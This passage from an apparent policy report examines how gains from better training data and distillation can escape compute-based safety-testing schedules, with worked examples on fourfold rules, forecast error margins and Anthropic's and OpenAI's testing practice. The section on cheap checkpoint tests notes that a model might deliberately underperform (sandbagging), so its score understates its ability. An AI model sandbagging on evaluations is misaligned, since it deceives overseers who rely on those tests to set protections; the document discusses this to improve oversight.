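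Comparisons of fine-tuning methods also depend on which compute is counted. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the electricity used to fine-tune OLMo 2 students, either on the existing answers in public datasets or on new answers from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. A student with 1 billion parameters took 7.00 kWh with the existing answers and 16.65 kWh with the new ones. The second figure includes generating the answers but not training the teacher. The new answers raised the student's average score only from 69% to 71% of the teacher's. For a student with 13 billion parameters, they took more energy and lowered the score from 99% to 85% of the teacher's.

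The existing answers in one of the datasets, OpenR1-Math, came from DeepSeek-R1, so the baseline student was also learning from a strong teacher, whose electricity use is not counted.

A teacher can be much more valuable for reasoning, where the alternative, reinforcement learning, takes a lot of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model may write a long solution and learn only whether the final answer was right. Thinking Machines Lab instead had the student write its own solutions while a teacher graded every token. According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a student trained this way reached 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The student therefore needed about a tenth of the compute for this stage, but 1,800 GPU hours is far too little to include training a capable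 teacher.

### Are synthetic gains easier to forecast?

There is some evidence that synthetic datasets rank more consistently than filtered ones, but not that small runs predict their results better. In the QualityPajama experiments, Ardalani and colleagues checked whether ranking the datasets by each scaling-law constant gave the same order on different test texts. Depending on the constant, the average rank correlation was 0.54 to 0.91 for the nine synthetic datasets and 0.32 to 0.46 for the 14 filtered ones.

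A developer who ranks synthetic corpora on one kind of text can therefore be more confident that the order will hold on another. The order may have held partly because the nine datasets differ so much, covering two styles of rephrasing and one of textbooks, each at three concentrations. The comparison was between test texts, so it doesn't show whether the order would hold between small and large runs.

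Kang and colleagues tested forecasts across scale by fitting curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicting the loss at 200 billion. The average error was 0.41%, which is good but no better than for natural text, and the test covered only a doubling of tokens.

A new teacher makes old pilot runs less useful because it changes the source of the data. Niklaus and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-parameter teachers on the same four rewriting tasks. Students averaged 16.6 with text from SmolLM2 and 14.5 with text from Qwen 3. DatologyAI also found that a teacher's general quality didn't predict the quality of its rewrites. The best teacher may also depend on the student's size. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, students with 1.2 billion parameters did best with the 1-billion-parameter teacher, and students with 2.9 billion did best with a 12-billion-parameter one, though the 12-billion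 teacher's advantage was close to the variation between seeds.

Strict distillation looks more predictable. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, whatever the teacher's size or training budget. Their formula predicted the student's loss to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it. In principle, a developer could measure a new teacher's loss and use it to forecast the student's. But they tested only one corpus and one family of models, and for a big run, a 1% error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute.

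Using a better teacher can also make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap, where past some point the student can no longer imitate the teacher well enough to benefit from its improvements. A forecast that assumes students gain more from stronger teachers could get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Repetitive text, familiar formats and the teacher's ceiling

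Teacher models tend to produce texts that resemble one another. Of 10,000 mathematics texts from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem". SmolLM2 followed instructions less well, and only 68% of a sample of its texts had complete solutions, yet student models learned more from them. Niklaus and colleagues think the greater variety of SmolLM2's texts made up for their mistakes. A rewrite can also lose details of its source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a small untrained rephraser that drifted into generic advice and summaries. Rewarding it for staying faithful to the page reduced this drift.

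Mixing in natural text helps restore variety, but the best proportion is unsettled. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% rephrased text gave the lowest loss, while Niklaus and colleagues got the highest benchmark scores with 60% to 80%. The choice of measure may explain much of this difference, because the loss test is mostly ordinary prose, whereas many benchmarks consist of short questions and answers, much like the rephrased text.

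That similarity can inflate a multiplier. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, rewriting web pages as tables, each with a question and answer, raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM. This alone adds about 1.6 points to the average of 12 tests. On HellaSwag, the same format scored 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. The researchers warn against confusing better data with text that merely matches the benchmarks' format. They found fewer leaked test passages in the rewritten text than in the original web pages, though a search for matching words misses paraphrased questions.

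The teacher also limits what distillation can achieve. In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student gets larger and trains longer, although some of their actual students did slightly better than their teachers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that high scores alone do not make a good teacher, which must also have abilities that the student's training did not already cover. Teachers from the same family with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were indistinguishable to the student. Distillation can therefore give a developer behind the frontier a very large compute multiplier when only the student's training compute is counted. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better teacher to copy, so it depends more on rewriting and on answers it can check.

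## Would a compute-based testing schedule miss capability gains from data?

A compute-based schedule that leaves out data would miss these gains, and the test would come late by the full size of the data multiplier. The multiplier may be hard to forecast, but a schedule that includes a forecast won't necessarily undercount, because the forecast can be too low or too high, making some tests late and others early. A developer can also avoid forecasting by measuring performance during training, but this works only if the tests cover the capability that improved and take place after it improved.

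### A fourfold rule with one factor missing

Suppose a developer must run its full safety tests whenever effective compute has risen fourfold since the last fully tested model. The next model uses 2.5 times as much training compute, and staff attribute another factor of 1.3 to known algorithmic improvements. It is also trained on a new corpus with a data multiplier of 3, but nobody has included that multiplier in the calculation.

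counted rise = 2.5 × 1.3 = 3.25

true rise = 2.5 × 1.3 × 3 = 9.75

The counted rise is below 4, so no test is due, although the true rise is more than twice the limit. If the developer keeps scaling up on the same corpus, the true rise will be 12 by the time the counted rise reaches 4 and a test is due. With the multiplier included, a test would have been due after a 1.03-fold increase in training compute (4 / (1.3 × 3)), so training on the new corpus with the old compute budget would almost have reached the limit.

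If the developer omits a data multiplier of m, a rule that requires testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute allows an increase of 4 × m between tests. A multiplier of 1.5, about the size researchers have measured for one round of filtering or deduplication, would use up all of Anthropic's old sixfold buffer (4 × 1.5 = 6).

The gap could be smaller, because gains from data and algorithms can overlap, as they did in Patel and Han's experiment. But the algorithmic gain here is small, so the true rise would still be 7.5 even if the overlap cancelled that gain completely.

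The factor of 1.3 also needs care, because a developer that applies a data multiplier to Anthropic's 2.8-fold annual figure, which already includes better data, counts part of the gain twice. The annual rate also depends on the size of the training run. After allowing for gains that depend on scale, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) rather than every eight (2.8-fold a year).

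### Bias and noise

The argument that developers will systematically undercount effective compute depends on them leaving out the data multiplier because nobody can know it before training. They could estimate it instead.

Leaving the multiplier out is the same as setting it to 1, which undercounts effective compute when the data has improved. Data usually improves, since developers rarely switch to a corpus that did worse in their pilot runs. Leaving the multiplier out therefore makes tests late on average. It overcounts effective compute only when the new data is worse for the capability in question, which can happen when a developer starts repeating text or removes dangerous material, as Moonshot did.

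An estimate behaves differently. Suppose the developer forecasts the rise in effective compute, and the forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. Their errors follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of one factor of 2, so about two-thirds of forecasts fall between half and twice the true value. If the true rise is 6x, the chance of a forecast below 4x is

Φ(ln(4/6) / ln 2) = Φ(−0.585) ≈ 0.28

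where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The developer would therefore miss a test that was due 28% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that a forecast triggers a test at other true values.

| True rise in effective compute | Chance that the forecast is above 4x |
|---|---|
| 2x | 16% |
| 3x | 34% |
| 4x | 50% |
| 6x | 72% |
| 9.75x | 90% |

For the model in the first example, whose true rise was 9.75x, even this poor forecast would trigger the test nine times out of ten, while setting the multiplier to 1 would never trigger it. Uncertainty about the multiplier is therefore a bad reason to leave it out.

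The noise still matters because a test that comes too early uses staff time and compute, while one that comes too late may leave a dangerous model without the right protections. A developer that cares mainly about safety should therefore prefer forecasts that err on the high side.

Some forecasts will still tend to be too high. A filter's multiplier can shrink as runs get larger, in which case a developer that applies the small-run value to a large run will overestimate the gain. Choosing the corpus with the best pilot result also biases the forecast upward. If 25 corpora were equally good, and each pilot estimate had an independent error of a factor of 2, the highest estimate would typically be almost four times the true value. But pilots can also understate a gain, as small random samples do with deduplication. Only a record of a developer's past forecasts and measured results would show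 whether its forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

### Raw compute, forecasts and checkpoints

The table applies three versions of the fourfold rule to the same example, with an algorithmic gain of 1.3 and a data multiplier of 3.

| Quantity that must rise fourfold | True rise when the test comes due | Available before training? | How it can miss a gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | 15.6x | Yes | Leaves out all such gains |
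| Forecast effective compute | Around 4x, but often half or twice that | As an estimate | The forecast is too low |
| Effective compute measured at checkpoints | The first checkpoint above 4x | No | The tests don't cover the capability, or the gain comes after the last checkpoint |

A schedule based on raw compute triggers testing the latest, but its timing is the most certain. A forecast lets a developer book staff and prepare security before the run starts. However, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on how regulators should use compute, judged forecasts of performance "still highly unreliable" and classed effective compute as impossible to measure before development.

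Measuring at checkpoints removes the need to work out whether the corpus, the architecture or the compute budget caused a gain.

Whether a compute-based schedule would miss capability gains from data depends on what the tests cover. If a developer combines ten domains into one figure using an equally weighted geometric mean, a fourfold gain in hacking alone raises that figure by a factor of only 4^(1/10), or about 1.15. Hacking would have to improve about a millionfold (4¹⁰) for the figure to rise fourfold. A separate trigger for each dangerous domain solves this, but each extra trigger adds another chance that noise will set off an unnecessary test.

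Whether the schedule misses these gains also depends on when the tests occur. A developer that tested after every 10% of the training compute could run its last scheduled test just before a short final phase like the one that greatly improved OLMo 2's school mathematics. It would need to test again at the end of that phase and once more after fine-tuning.

Anthropic aimed to finish full testing and decide what to do within about a month of a model reaching the fourfold mark. A checkpoint schedule therefore has to allow for what the model learns while staff are still testing an earlier copy.

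### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the fourfold threshold

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when its first policy was in force. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best, but did not reach the fourfold effective-compute threshold for the full set of tests. Anthropic had already run those tests on Opus.

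Some of the improvements were large all the same.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding (Anthropic's internal test) | 38% | 64% |
| MATH (mathematical problem solving) | 60.1% | 71.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 59.4% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 84.9% | 92.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, five examples given) | 86.8% | 88.7% |

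In the agentic coding test, each model received an open-source codebase and a description of a bug fix or new feature. It could write code, run it and correct its own mistakes. A problem counted as solved only if the code passed every hidden test. The test for dangerous autonomy was similar, so the biggest jump in the table was in an ability close to one that Anthropic was monitoring.

The published evidence doesn't show that a fourfold rule would have missed a dangerous gain from data. A rise from 38% to 64% can correspond to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute. For instance, if doubling effective compute doubled the odds of solving a problem, the rise would require a 2.9-fold increase. Much of the coding gain may also have come from fine-tuning, which Anthropic's later policy covered with the calendar limit instead of the fourfold rule.

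The weights in Anthropic's calculation and its method for counting a model trained on unusually many tokens could also have mattered. The addendum doesn't give the training compute, an effective-compute estimate or a breakdown of the gain by cause. The case still shows that a developer can see a large jump in a risk-relevant skill while its own count of effective compute stays below the threshold.

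Anthropic tested the model anyway. It said that regular testing before a frontier release is important even when the policy doesn't require it, that the best interval between tests was still unknown, and that practice would improve the tests for later models. It also cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit to run targeted tests before major releases.

The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and autonomy. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly finished version of the model, and METR did an initial study of the model's autonomy. Anthropic found that the model had improved in risk-relevant areas, but not enough to cross its safety thresholds, so it kept the existing protections.

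Anthropic has handled later models similarly. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that the model met neither the fourfold condition nor the six-month one relative to Opus 4, but that the company ran automated tests voluntarily. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 5, although the model did not advance the company's frontier. According to the *Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation of AI research.

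In practice, the decision to release a model led to tests whether or not the formula called for them. These tests can catch a gain that the formula undercounted, but they come after training and don't cover a model that a company keeps for internal use.

### Calendar limits and rules about data changes

A calendar limit is the simplest fix because it doesn't require an estimate of the multiplier, but a lot can change between two test dates. Anthropic estimated that the industry's effective compute grew about twelvefold a year before counting post-training, or about 3.4-fold in six months and 1.9-fold in three. If an unusually good corpus added another factor of 3, the rise would be about 10-fold over six months and 5.6-fold over three, so only the three-month interval would keep the model within a sixfold buffer.

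But short intervals can make the tests worse. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days after the three-month deadline, and that the delay had allowed better work. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A rushed test that leaves out such techniques may underestimate a model and miss the gains that earlier testing is meant to catch.

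Another fix is to test after any major change in data. This accounts for data directly, but "major" is hard to define. A rule based on the share of new tokens would have missed the 576 million tokens that more than doubled OLMo 2's school mathematics score. A better rule would list the kinds of change that count, such as a new teacher model, a new final-phase mixture, a much looser or stricter filter, or a large new source on a sensitive subject.

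Developers adjust their data all the time, so a month of full testing after each change would be impractical. Each change could instead trigger a short set of automated tests. Outsiders would have trouble enforcing this rule, because they usually can't see what is in the training data.

### Cheap tests at checkpoints

Automated tests need little staff time, so a developer can run them on many checkpoints. The developer should set the pass mark low, because the tests are used to decide when a slower, more careful test is worthwhile. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic chose scores as a conservative sign that the model was approaching a dangerous level. If the model had reached them, the company planned to convene a council of staff and outside experts to decide whether to test further or strengthen its protections.

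A low score on a cheap test is weaker evidence than a high one. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter the results, and that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can also choose convenient tests, and a model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Safety training can also lower scores, because a model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer. Anthropic tried to correct for refusals when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but warned that the results might still be too low.

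These weaknesses affect any measurement of effective compute that relies on the same tests. If sandbagging halves a model's score, the baseline curve gives too low an estimate of effective compute, and the developer tests late even though it never had to forecast the effect of the data.

### Safety margins sized to the forecast error

A developer that relies on forecasts can lower the trigger to allow for their errors. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of missing a true fourfold rise, and the typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of s. If forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, it should test when the forecast rise reaches

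4 / s^1.645

| Typical error, s | Forecast rise at which to test |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.0x |
| 1.5 | 2.1x |
| 2 | 1.3x |
| 3 | 0.7x |

With a typical error of 1.2, the margin is practical. With an error of 2, the developer has to test any model with a forecast rise of 1.3x or more, which includes most new models worth training. A true rise of only 1.5x would then trigger a test about 59% of the time. With an error of 3, the developer would have to test even a model it expected to be somewhat worse than the last one.

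For the largest runs, errors of a factor of 2 in effective compute are realistic even when the forecast loss is only half a percent off. With a proper margin for such errors, a fourfold rule is hardly different from a rule to test every new model, and it would be simpler to adopt the latter openly.

A margin can also depend on how close the last model came to a dangerous level. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was only just below a threshold. This adds tests where testing late would do the most harm, but it relies on accurate measurement of the last model.

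### Broad capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A rule could require new tests whenever a model scores a set number of points above the last fully tested one, whatever caused the improvement. The rule would need no baseline recipe, and outsiders could calculate the score for any model they had access to.

An overall index can hide differences between domains. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists scores from September 2026 for two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led the software engineering version by 167 to 164. If a developer went from a model with Astra's scores to one with Fable's, the overall index would fall by two points while software engineering rose by three, so a rule based on the overall score would not trigger a test.

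Indices for separate domains reduce this problem, but few public benchmarks cover dangerous capabilities, and a corpus can raise an index just because its text resembles the benchmarks. A broad index works best as a supplement to direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

### The case for compute as a first filter

All these repairs add cost or judgement, which helps explain why lawmakers chose raw compute. Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of that choice. They argue that training compute is:

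- related to capability and therefore, roughly, to risk;
- easy to calculate;
- hard to reduce without making the model worse, for a given architecture and algorithm;
- known approximately before training starts;
- open to outside checks, for example by the company that supplies the computers, without revealing the developer's methods;
- proportional to the cost of training, so that small developers mostly escape the rules.

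They accept that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. They propose using a compute threshold to identify the models that deserve attention and to trigger duties such as notification and testing. Test results would then determine which protections a model needs. The law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position and adds that any threshold should come with a procedure for updating it.

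Heim and Koessler rated effective compute a better indicator of risk than raw compute, but harder to measure and check, and easier to manipulate. Developers would have to agree on a performance measure, on when in a model's life to apply it, and on how much prompting to allow. They therefore recommended effective compute for companies' internal use but not for regulation. They also suggested that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

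They acknowledge that their defence does not account for data quality. When developers divide their compute budgets well between model size and data, training compute indicates roughly how much data they used but not how good it was, and there is no standard measure of data quality to use alongside it.

How much this gap matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is a first filter, it only has to catch the most capable models. A leading developer with an excellent corpus will usually also use a very large amount of compute, so its model will be above the threshold anyway. The models the threshold misses are more likely to come from developers somewhat behind the frontier.

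A testing schedule is harder to design than a filter because it has to catch jumps in capability between two models from the same developer. Both models may be far above any legal threshold, and the second may have used little more compute than the first. Heim and Koessler's defence is convincing for the filter but gives little support for using raw compute to decide when to retest.

### What critics would measure instead

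Some critics object to using raw compute even as a filter. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the AI developer Cohere, lists data quality among the reasons why more compute need not mean more risk. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) warns that future breakthroughs might come from better data or more efficient methods. Both points are sound, but neither gives regulators another number they could know before training.

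Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that a simple total of training compute worked fairly well when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of that total. According to the paper, different kinds of operations now contribute very different amounts to capability.

The main example is training for reasoning. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, although the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This comparison assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is a guess, and o1 also used more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model.

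These results weaken Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining compute. They recommended this partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that compute, and at most about 14%, for the large models they knew of. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on synthetic text, and Epoch AI estimates that generating that text alone took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

Gains from pretraining data may be easier to handle than sudden gains at a single company. Epoch AI notes that if algorithmic progress in pretraining were the only change, regulators could respond by updating their thresholds periodically. Updates would also work for steady, industry-wide gains from data. The 12-fold gain from public web corpora between 2019 and 2025 is about 1.5-fold a year. If that rate held at large scale, a threshold would have to fall by about a third each year to keep pace. Updates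 can't deal with a sudden gain at one company, because regulators would learn of it too late.

Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let more developers reach any given level of capability, so a lower threshold would put duties on smaller companies and universities and give regulators more to supervise. They also think it might be reasonable to raise a threshold if experience shows that models of a certain size are safe.

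Critics have more often suggested adding to compute thresholds than replacing them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes more transparency and monitoring of other inputs, including data, algorithmic innovation and the compute used to run models. Epoch AI suggests research into better compute metrics, a wider range of capability tests, and rules that apply to whole companies or to particular uses of AI. Company-wide rules would remove the need to decide which model has crossed a threshold, but the company would still have to decide when to test each model.

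Recent practice has moved towards testing unfinished models. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that preliminary tests of Astra, still in development, could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this result and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and to put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

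OpenAI based these decisions on the incident and the model's capabilities, not on a compute count, so a capability gain from better data would have had the same effect as one from more compute. It also began to require closer monitoring during reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. But OpenAI could get Astra's test results only after training the model far enough to have the capability. Any earlier warning would have had to come from a forecast or from the size of the planned training run.
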